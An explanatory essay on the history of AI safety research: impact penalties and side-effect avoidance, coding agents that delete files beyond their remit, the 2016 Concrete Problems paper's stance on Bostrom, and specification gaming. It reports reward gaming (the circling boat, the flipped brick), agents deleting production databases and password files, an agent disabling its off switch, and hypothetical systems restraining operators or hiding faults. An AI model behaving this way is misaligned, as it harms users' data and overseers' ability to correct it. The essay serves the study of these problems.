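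Suppose the robot loses one point for each step on which the vase differs from the baseline, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If it rescues the vase on step 2 and then leaves it alone, it loses 19 points of its 50-point reward and finishes with 31. If it collects the reward and returns the vase to the belt, so that the vase breaks on step 6, it loses only four points and finishes with 46. Krakovna and colleagues' robot put the vase back in this way when the penalty treated distant states as less reachable than near ones. It left the vase alone when the penalty counted only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and drew no penalty. Leike and colleagues had warned of this kind of overcompensation a year earlier.

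*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) changed the baseline by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing all along. The robot is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and the safe vase then becomes part of the baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, with every measure they tried, this change removed the incentive to put the vase back.

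*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure of this method. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. To catch delayed effects, the method simulates what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on, so it penalizes the robot for the broken vase when the robot opens the door. But once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase anyway. The robot has already received the penalty and gains nothing by closing the door.

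They therefore recommended going back to a baseline in which the robot has been passive from the beginning. Their new method starts from the idea that a broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. The robot gets extra reward for every future task it could still do, as long as the task would also have been possible if it had done nothing. Without that condition, the robot took the sushi away from the customer, presumably to keep tasks involving sushi available.

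With exact calculations, the method avoided both interference and side effects on four boards. On a fifth board, which had three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated it caused about one side effect per episode on that board, compared with three for a robot without the method's reward.

The 2020 baseline gives the robot a reason to close the door, but it may also give it a reason to return the rescued vase to the belt. Both actions undo the robot's effect on the world, and the formula doesn't distinguish effects people wanted from effects they didn't. The problem probably remains, because Krakovna and colleagues show that, in worlds without chance events, their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with this baseline, and none of their five boards includes a vase to rescue. They left the choice of baseline to future work.

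### Charging for gains

Turner and colleagues' own measure, attainable utility preservation, is the closest to Bostrom's worry about resources. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates how much reward it could collect after a given action and how much after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these differences, divided by the total available after doing nothing and multiplied by a weight, λ. As few as five random functions stopped the robot from pushing the box into the corner. A box stuck in a corner interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify.

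The weight λ needs to be chosen with care, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after that. It therefore gives up the whole of λ by finishing the task. If the task is worth 1, finishing gives the agent a net gain of 1 − λ, so with λ above 1 it never finishes.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, but Turner and colleagues penalize gains too. They considered a robot whose makers are about to switch it off. If it hid in the factory, it would keep its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. That is a gain compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

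The same reasoning applies to gathering resources. An agent with more computers and factories could do better at almost any goal, so attainable utility preservation penalizes acquiring them. Relative reachability would penalize the stockpile only if it put other states out of reach. Attainable utility preservation also suits Bostrom's paperclip examples, where the AI keeps building for tiny gains in certainty, because even a modest penalty would outweigh a tiny gain. In theory, then, it covers infrastructure profusion much better than a penalty on empowerment does. The connection has outlasted the original experiments, and Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reprints the paper.

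The evidence comes from small boards, however, and a version that learned by trial and error, without a model of its world, still disabled its off switch because the benefit of doing so came too late to show up in a one-step comparison. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can hinder useful work more than penalising losses does. A more basic problem is that an agent with an impact penalty maximises reward minus penalty, which is just another objective. The robot that puts the vase back has already satisfied such an objective in a way nobody wanted, and a more capable agent might find other ways.

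### From vases to deleted files

By the early 2020s, some researchers were using "negative side effects" for more ordinary failures. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. They observe that discussion had often highlighted catastrophes, and argue that milder harms deserve equal attention because they are more frequent and often overlooked. They also tie side effects less closely to indifference. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The cars' objective of not hitting things was fine, but they had no information that edging forward would startle the birds.

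Reinforcement-learning researchers still use the term and the tests. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) trains agents on the box board and on a task in which a vase may fall off a conveyor belt. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents attainable utility preservation as a method of "side-effect avoidance" and adjusts λ while the agent runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests language-model agents on the 2017 box board and adds text versions of the Gridworlds problems, including one about migrating a database.

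Negative side effects have become common in software agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, but researchers mostly study them there under other names. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call them overeager behaviour and treat them as a problem of authorisation. In one test, a user asks for a folder to be tidied that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four coding agents in their illustration deleted the password file. They also cite two real incidents, in which a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent erased the company PocketOS's production database and its backup in 2026. They relate their work to alignment research by referring to specification gaming, not impact penalties.

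*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) calls negative side effects "boundary violations". The agents it covers modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks and left behind unrequested scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) uses yet another name, listing "data-destructive actions" as a risk, and warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can conceal dangerous operations. During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the model's work, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test and reports that the model went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the newer model as less likely to take destructive actions and better at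 staying within its "authorized scope".

OpenAI still uses the words "side effects" in its documents. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, mentions "controlling side effects" (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses a similar phrase about agents that fill in details for themselves. But both use it as an ordinary expression, without defining a penalty or baseline. Also, not every deletion fits the 2016 category. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model wiped several users' home directories after mishandling a variable that stored a folder's location. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, and it looks more like incompetence than a badly chosen objective.

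The change of name seems to reflect a real difference in the problem. Suppose a folder holds a scratch file and a password file, and an agent can delete files but not restore them. Each file can be present or absent, so there are four possible states, and deleting either file makes two of them unreachable. The relative reachability penalty is therefore the same for both deletions, although the user asked for the scratch file to be deleted and would be horrified to lose the password file. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could give some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people. But designers would then mostly have to find out what people care about, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

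Work on software agents has tended to rely on permission instead. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of matched cases when the prompt left this out. OpenHands, another coding agent, asks before continuing and overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for three more permissive products.

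*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) lists side-effect avoidance in reinforcement learning among "several names" for the concern that an agent may change the world in ways nobody requested. In the paper's system, people label every tool by its effect, and the agent must get the user's confirmation before using a destructive one. Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone once the recipients have read it. Small models trained this way became much better at the tasks, but the habit of asking first carried over only partly to tools they hadn't seen before.

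## Why did the 2016 authors leave superintelligence out?

Amodei and his co-authors deliberately kept to examples of systems far less intelligent than the people who built them, such as a robot that breaks a vase or a program that deletes the wrong file. They cited Bostrom's book and explained why they preferred not to build on his argument.

### Unnecessary and imprecise

Amodei and colleagues write in their introduction that public discussion of accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective. They argue that people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which can lead to needless speculation that lacks precision. They cite two critics of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, on the lack of precision. They wanted to start instead from "practical (though often quite general) issues with modern ML techniques".

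Towards the end, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a "futurist community" that worries about the long-term effects of AI. This community includes Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. The paper acknowledges that MIRI had studied some of the same problems, including wireheading, but "at a more philosophical level" and with little attention to modern machine learning. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

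None of this means that Bostrom was wrong. Whether a scenario is necessary depends on its purpose. You don't need a superintelligence to show that a robot can score well by closing its eyes, but you can't easily judge how much that matters without some view of what a more capable system would do with the same flaw. The authors seem to have recognized this. Olah described the five problems as minor today but important for future systems. In their conclusion, Amodei and colleagues call the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" than the risk of small ones and ask for an approach that stays relevant as systems become more powerful.

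### An argument about smiling faces

Two of the six authors had argued about one of Bostrom's main examples before his book came out. On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student there, met Yudkowsky and two others to discuss MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all participants had approved. Yudkowsky described an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that this class of failure seemed implausible to them.

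Their reasons are in the edited transcript, which MIRI (2014) also released. Steinhardt called the AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional", since a system that could not tell happiness from a smiley face could hardly do everything else required of it. Amodei thought it had "a very brittle model of the world". Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference perfectly and had been achieving its goal all along. He blamed the programmers, who had watched it make people happy 10,000 times and trusted that record without knowing its goal.

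The argument behind this was that experience corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken goals. An AI that expects things to fall upwards will keep failing until it corrects that belief. But if a tenth of its goal is wrong, the other nine-tenths give it no way to detect the error. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would have mistaken beliefs about the world and fail before they threatened anyone, so being safe and working properly might go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said it could work without being safe.

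By 2016, Amodei and Steinhardt had co-authored a paper that made much the same distinction between wrong objectives and failures of learning. It treats a wrong objective as harmful however well the system learns. The meeting may not have influenced the paper, but the paper's position is hard to reconcile with dismissing the smiling-faces AI as broken.

Steinhardt had also advised Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, to talk about poorly engineered systems and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones instead of self-improving superintelligence, in a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He disagreed with some of MIRI's views, including the orthogonality thesis, but still thought the safety of autonomous systems was really important. He argued that other researchers could likewise take up the work without accepting the controversial claims. He also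 wanted to turn one very hard problem into a scale of problems that began with current systems, because he thought this was a much better way to make progress.

Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He reported that some people disliked that framing because they expected it to draw researchers into barely valuable work. He also worried that, while engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, a self-improving AI might be too capable for that. Steinhardt conceded that the work useful on the easier problems might be entirely different from the work needed for the harder ones, but he still thought it more promising to start with the easier ones.

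### Amodei's "tactical" difference

The best evidence of motive from the time of the paper is Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview Amodei gave that August to Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Amodei's interest in safety had begun with ordinary failures. Speech recognisers did well on clean recordings of unaccented Americans but terribly on accents or background noise. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. When he looked for research on such failures, he found it scattered across largely unrelated literatures, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks.

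He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He found their work "quite thought provoking", but believed that researchers who wanted to know how machine learning goes wrong should, for the time being, stick to the kinds of system people were building. He saw "a middle space" between the technical literature and the visionary writing, where researchers could think concretely about present systems and those of the next few years.

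Amodei said that if an extremely powerful system had the problems in the paper, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He accepted that people might face those scenarios eventually and was glad that somebody was thinking about them, "but my difference is more tactical". He wanted an empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher guesses that a system has some problem, tests the guess, finds that the system has only part of the problem, and tries again.

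There are reasons for caution about this account. The Future of Life Institute, which published the interview, was concerned with long-term risk, so Amodei had an incentive to stress common ground. He also spoke mainly for himself, and Steinhardt's disagreements with MIRI in 2014 had gone beyond tactics. Still, the explanation fits what the six authors published. In their acknowledgements, they thank machine-learning researchers alongside people close to Bostrom and MIRI, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Paul Christiano, one of the six.

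In the interview, Amodei said that people avoid doing damage while they work because they have common sense, which the machines of the time lacked. This hints at a deeper difference from Bostrom, whose superintelligence would know that people value the vase but would break it anyway if its goal gave the vase no weight. If a lack of common sense were the whole problem, side effects should become rarer as systems learned more about people, which is not what the paper says about wrong objectives. Amodei was probably just simplifying for a general audience, but he left out the part of Bostrom's argument that he and Steinhardt had resisted in 2013.

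### Praise from both camps

Journalists mostly treated the paper as a relief. MIT Technology Review described Google as trying to find "a middle way" in a debate where some experts thought talk of superintelligence was harming the field. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) told readers they could put away their plans for underground bunkers. Gizmodo joked that the researchers had oddly chosen to write about a cleaning robot instead of a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us.

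Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, had complained that discussions of AI's dangers were too vague for scientists and engineers to use. He liked the paper's new scenarios because they were specific enough to allow real research, but he thought it was still unclear whether the experiments would be useful in practice. He told MIT Technology Review that the paper came from "the right people asking the right questions", and that time would tell about the right answers. Amodei repeated the first part of this remark to Baum.

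People who worried about the long term were just as pleased. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a "milestone" and thought its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. A MIRI newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website called the agenda "very promising". Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in risks from advanced AI, recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable those risks were. Much of this praise came from people with ties to the authors. Krakovna had given them detailed feedback, and four of them were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Etzioni's approval is better evidence that the change of framing had won over a sceptic, and he could give it without changing his mind about superintelligence.

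In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed AI's risk to human survival explicitly and at length. They suggested this was partly because most work relevant to survival also bears on smaller problems of safety and ethics, and researchers explain it through those problems "for the sake of concreteness". They cited the 2016 paper on this point and called the overlap "a feature, not a bug", since present-day versions of a problem can lead to fruitful collaborations. But they warned that a technique that works today and fails on more powerful systems could give people a false sense of security.

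Critch and Krueger also thought that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. If so, an author who finds superintelligence too speculative can still write about catastrophe. The 2016 authors had largely set both aside.

### MIRI keeps the capable machine

Five weeks after the Google paper appeared, MIRI published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), an agenda that also started from machine learning but was about much more capable systems. Several of its eight research topics resemble the problems in the Google paper. For example, MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), pairs "impact measures" with negative side effects and "generalizable environmental goals" with reward hacking.

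Taylor and colleagues want solutions that will still work on systems far more capable than today's. They consider it unsatisfactory in the long term to depend on a system's ignorance of something it could discover, or on its failure to think of a particular strategy. Some of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues suggested for reward hacking would not meet this standard. Blinding an agent to the source of its reward relies on its ignorance, and a trip wire works only if the agent does not recognise it. Both could still be useful to an engineer working on the systems of 2016.

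Taylor and colleagues also explain why greater capability might make matters worse. If a program learns to play a video game by maximising its score, making it smarter also makes it better at finding glitches that yield enormous scores, so it can become less likely to win in the way people intended. They also argue, citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that a system that knows its programmers would repair a faulty objective has an incentive to hide the fault.

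Jessica Taylor gave a homelier example in a talk that year, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A robot's only goal is that there should be a sandwich in the room. If it walks over and makes one, it has a 99.9% chance of success, and part of the remaining risk is that somebody will switch it off. A plan that also stops people from interfering might raise the chance to 99.9999%. Counting a sandwich as worth 1, the second plan is better by

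$0.999999 - 0.999 = 0.000999$

This is tiny, but a robot that weighs nothing else will choose the higher-scoring plan. This is not reward hacking, because the robot's goal really is to have a sandwich, and it makes one. Taylor mentions three possible responses. Designers could penalise large effects on the world, and on these figures a penalty worth a thousandth of a sandwich would be enough. They could build a robot that stops looking for better plans once it has one with a 99.9% chance of working. Or they could study the strategies that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring money and computers, and try to design a system that has no incentive to use them.

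Experiments alone could miss the problem in this example. The sandwich-making robot would score better by restraining its operators, but a robot in 2016 had no realistic way to do so. Researchers who tested one would have seen it make sandwiches, but learned little about what a robot with more options would do given the same goal.

MIRI did not present its agenda as a rebuttal. Taylor and colleagues describe the Google paper as "appropriately, more concrete" and say that conversations with Christiano inspired some of their own topics. In its announcement, MIRI explains that its older agenda, from 2014, started with the long-term problems that people understood least, whereas the Google paper started with those most applicable to current systems. MIRI planned to split its time about equally between its old agenda and its new one.

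MIRI also changed the title of the 2014 agenda from "Aligning superintelligence with human interests" to "Agent foundations for aligning machine intelligence with human interests". MIRI said the new title made it clearer how the two agendas were related, and Taylor still named a smarter-than-human system as the target in her talk, so the change wasn't necessarily a retreat from the word "superintelligence".

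### Is "accident" the right word?

To anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument, "accident" is an odd word. It suggests a single departure from normal behaviour, like a crane dropping its load. But Bostrom's superintelligence is behaving normally when it paralyses people's faces, and would do so every time. Someone who hears "accident" may look for a malfunction and expect that engineers can fix it.

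This criticism doesn't apply to what the paper claims. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a person wanted a certain task done and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". A system that works flawlessly can fit that description, because the definition depends on what the designer intended. They also remark that when an agent exploits a programming error in its reward function, this is "not a bug" from the agent's point of view, but how its environment works.

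The criticism of the word "accident" itself is stronger. Engadget reported that the researchers' main worry was sloppy design, although they had argued against blaming bad objectives on incompetent designers. The word also covers ordinary mistakes, such as a robot pushing a wet mop into a socket while it is still learning, so readers can easily assume that the other problems are of the same sort. "Misspecified objective" would have been more precise for reward hacking and side effects, but it would not have fitted the rest of the paper, which is presumably why the authors needed a broader term.

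### Crashes, viewing records and a cancer tool

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) also think the vocabulary is too narrow, but their reason is that it describes machines and leaves out the organisations that run them. They compared three of the five problems with real cases, but reward hacking was not among them.

Their strongest cases are two fatal crashes in which people failed to use a safety mechanism. They discuss the crashes under safe exploration because both companies were using cars on public roads to gather data for improving their software. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing away from a crosswalk after its software failed to identify her. The car's human operator was looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked afterwards how operators had behaved, though they could. US investigators put the crash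 down to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did not, and investigators blamed overreliance on automation and the car's poor method of checking that the driver was engaged.

Raji and Dobbe question the assumption, in work on side effects, that designers mean well. Netflix's competition to improve its recommendations led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. Raji and Dobbe argue that whoever controls a system may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on people with less influence. Other harms come from building the system. Developers of facial recognition need millions of faces, and poorly paid workers label images that are sometimes graphic. An impact penalty on the finished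 system's actions would not count these harms, because they occur before the system acts.

Their medical case is weaker. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on treatment. Privacy law made patients' records unavailable, so the tool relied on guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe say that it could not adapt in 2018, when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer based on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease. They present this as a reason the project closed, but the article they cite for the closure dates from 2017. By their own account, no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient. The case shows the problem with relying on a proxy, but nobody seems to have been harmed.

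Part of this critique concerns subjects outside the paper's scope. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only accidents and lists privacy, fairness and policy as separate subjects that deserve work. It also describes avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests. The criticism based on the crashes is harder to dismiss, because they were clearly accidents. The 2016 categories can account for a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian, but they don't help explain why a company that could supervise its operators hardly did so. Readers could be expected to compare the paper's list with actual accident reports, because the paper focuses on practical failures rather than hypothetical ones.

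### Which of Bostrom's claims did they reject?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" rejects none of the five claims outright. It asserts that a system can meet its goal in a way that goes against its makers' intent. Its definition of an accident includes "unexpected results", so it also keeps the claim that the makers did not foresee how the system would meet the goal.

Amodei and his colleagues postponed the question of catastrophe. Amodei thought extreme scenarios might arise one day, and he hoped that work on present problems would shed light on them. The paper comes closest to the subject where it notes that systems in direct control of industrial processes could do harm that people "cannot necessarily correct or oversee", which is Bostrom's worry about correction applied to industrial systems.

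"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not mention that a machine may know what its makers meant. Steinhardt, a co-author, had already considered this. In the 2013 transcript that MIRI released, he says that an AI would form concepts of everything people care about, if only to predict what they will do, but that nothing would connect those concepts to its actions. This is very nearly Bostrom's position. The paper may have omitted it because no system in 2016 understood people well enough for anyone to test it.

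Amodei and colleagues came nearest to denying the remaining claim, that a machine's conduct while it is weak gives no warning. Amodei's feedback loop depends on weak systems showing at least some of the failures that stronger ones would have. Yudkowsky had told him in 2013 that he did not expect a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on a chart, and that he would be much more optimistic if he did. Amodei and colleagues do not argue the point either way, but in practice they bet that Yudkowsky was at least partly wrong. The bet was reasonable, because researchers can learn how a bad objective makes a weak system misbehave even if a weak system's good behaviour proves nothing about a strong one.

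## How did "specification gaming" become a common name?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) explained reward hacking mostly through an imaginary cleaning robot. Over the next four years, researchers gathered dozens of real cases, and many began calling the behaviour specification gaming. The term means that a system satisfies its objective as literally written without producing the result people wanted. It seems to have spread more because of a well-kept list of examples than because of any new theory.

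### The boat that kept circling

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a reinforcement learner they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

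Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say that each target is worth 10 points, and that a boat can finish the course in a minute and hit 30 targets on the way, which earns 300 points. In the lagoon, a circle takes five seconds and knocks over three targets, so a minute of circling earns

$12 \times 30 = 360$

A prize for finishing would help only if it were large enough. With a prize of 100 points, finishing the race is worth 400, which beats a minute of circling. But if the boat can circle for two minutes, it earns 720, so the prize has to be more than 420. If there is no time limit and later points count in full, no fixed prize is large enough.

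Clark and Amodei thought the agent could have learned from recordings of people playing, since almost everyone tries to finish. They also thought a person could have judged its attempts, and that even a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Another suggestion was to train a system on many similar games, so that it could infer that racing games are usually about finishing. But they noted that a system that had learned from video games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty might apply that lesson where the consequences are serious.

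### Which extra rewards are safe?

If a designer rewards the boat only for crossing the finish line, an untrained agent that steers at random might never earn a reward to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping.

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned reward for staying upright and for getting closer to a goal, but had no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride around the goal in a stable loop. If, for example, it earned 1 point per metre of approach, a loop that took it five metres closer and then five metres away would earn 5 points each time.

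A year later, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added rewards are safe. They mention a football robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it as fast as it could. Their solution is to choose a function Φ that gives every state a number, called its potential, and to pay the agent for each move from state *s* to state *s′* an extra

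$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Over a long run, the extra payments add up to

$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$

because every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't choose its starting state $s_0$, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount, and whichever was best before is still the best. (If the run can end, the final state needs a potential of zero.) Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some task in which it changes the best policy. A designer who doesn't know much about the environment therefore has no other safe choice.

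For the bicycle, the potential Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. If we ignore discounting, riding five metres towards the goal earns 5 points, riding five metres away loses 5, and the loop earns nothing. The targets in the lagoon were flawed because they rewarded the boat for going in a circle. A full circle returns the boat to the same place with the same three targets standing, so any reward based on potentials would total zero, but the boat gets 30 points.

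The theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change the best policy. If the original reward is wrong, the agent will still do the wrong thing. CoastRunners' targets were part of the game's own scoring system, which OpenAI used unchanged, so there was no original reward for finishing that the targets could have distorted. For the theorem to help, someone would first have had to add a reward for finishing.

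### Specification and robustness

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, published by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind in November 2017, includes a miniature boat race. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point per step. Over 100 steps, a boat that moves on and off a single arrow tile enters it 50 times and scores 150 − 100 = 50. Sailing laps earns the same score, so the visible reward does not favor laps. A hidden score measures progress around the track, and it is close to zero for the boat that moves back and forth. Both learning programs they tried ended up moving back and forth instead of completing the course.

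"AI Safety Gridworlds" uses the hidden scores to sort safety problems by cause. If the visible reward and the hidden score are the same and the agent still does badly, it has a robustness problem. For example, agents trained to cross a lake of lava by a bridge sometimes ran straight at the lava when the bridge was moved by one square. If the visible reward and the hidden score differ, the agent has a specification problem. Specification problems include side effects and "reward gaming", the paper's name for exploiting an unintended loophole in the reward.

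The 2016 paper had already separated wrong objectives from mistakes of learning, but the Gridworlds let researchers measure the difference. Leike and colleagues concluded that specification problems should probably be a higher priority for safety research, because an agent trained on a faulty reward has no reason to correct it.

Leike and colleagues discuss the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it never sees. In another of their tests, the agent has to water tomatoes and gets reward for the number that look watered. It can put a bucket over its head, which makes all of them look watered. According to the objection, the agent can't be expected to know that this isn't an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. They reply that designers will make such mistakes with rewards in practice, and that researchers should look for agents that follow the spirit of an objective,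 perhaps by asking people for advice.

The Gridworlds paper discussed the long term more openly than the 2016 paper had. Leike and colleagues chose the tests with very powerful agents in mind, including artificial general intelligence. One test checks whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is away, and they compared such behavior to Bostrom's treacherous turn. They also thanked Bostrom for feedback.

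### A list on a personal blog

Researchers who breed programs by artificial evolution had their own stories, which they mostly shared by word of mouth. In March 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, with first-hand accounts that they had checked. In one, a system for repairing software had to make a faulty program produce a sorted list. The repaired program always produced an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, a program playing noughts and crosses on a very large board made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

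On 2 April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on the Gridworlds, posted *Specification gaming examples in AI* on her personal blog. Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others had already made lists of AI systems misbehaving. Krakovna merged these into a single spreadsheet with a short description and a source for each case, and added a form for anyone to submit more. She called specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" and tried to include only clear hacks, leaving out solutions that were merely poor or surprising.

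The name "specification gaming" suited the list because not every system on it has a reward. An evolved program has a fitness score instead, and some of the other systems have neither. One of these is CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how CycleGAN passed the test of recovering the original photograph by hiding its details in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph although the map showed only plain grey. The name also looks like a blend of the Gridworlds' "specification problems" and "reward gaming", though Krakovna may have arrived at it some other way.

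The list began with 30 cases, and contributors had added 20 more by about the end of 2019. It had around 60 by April 2020 and 62 in a later copy that includes a case from 2021, so most of the growth came in the first two years. Krakovna had spent only about ten hours on the list when it reached 50. She thought people used it because it was fun to read, had a consistent format and was open to contributions. Some readers said they used to have to make up examples when discussing AI risk, and now had real ones with sources.

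People often confuse the list with an essay on specification gaming that Krakovna and eight colleagues published at DeepMind two years later, in April 2020. Researchers usually cite a 2020 publication for the term. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does, as does *AI Finds A Way*, which Krakovna co-wrote. But the term was already among the keywords of *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) when a journal published that paper in April 2019. Manheim notes that these failures have various names, including OpenAI's "faulty reward functions".

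The names still overlap. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people use "reward hacking" only for what a system does during training and prefer "specification gaming" for what it does once people are using it.

### A success for the algorithm

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that whether gaming counts as a failure depends on what you are trying to build. A researcher who designs learning algorithms wants them to find high-scoring solutions to whatever objective they receive, so exploiting a loophole is a good sign. It is a problem for a researcher who wants a robot to do something useful, but the fault lies in the specification rather than the algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in the specification, along with the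 reward function.

Their main example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the agent got reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face while it wasn't touching the brick. That face is one brick's height above the table when the red brick is on top of the blue one, but also when the red brick is lying upside down on the table (ignoring the studs). Turning a brick over is much easier than stacking it, so the agent did that instead.

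The designer could rule this out by also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are obvious once you have seen the upside-down brick, and nobody would think to mention them to a person.

Krakovna and colleagues put the upside-down brick on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol and say there is no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones. That seems right if "objective" means judging only by the score and the agent's behaviour, because the difference depends on what people wanted.

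They also argue, much as Taylor and colleagues had in 2016, that exact specification can matter more as algorithms improve. A poor learner might never discover the lagoon in CoastRunners, so its designers would have no reason to suspect the scoring system. Better algorithms also find good solutions that weaker ones miss, so they don't always behave worse. Krakovna and colleagues give reasons for their claim but no measurements, and in 2020 they had no results from a series of increasingly capable systems on the same flawed task.

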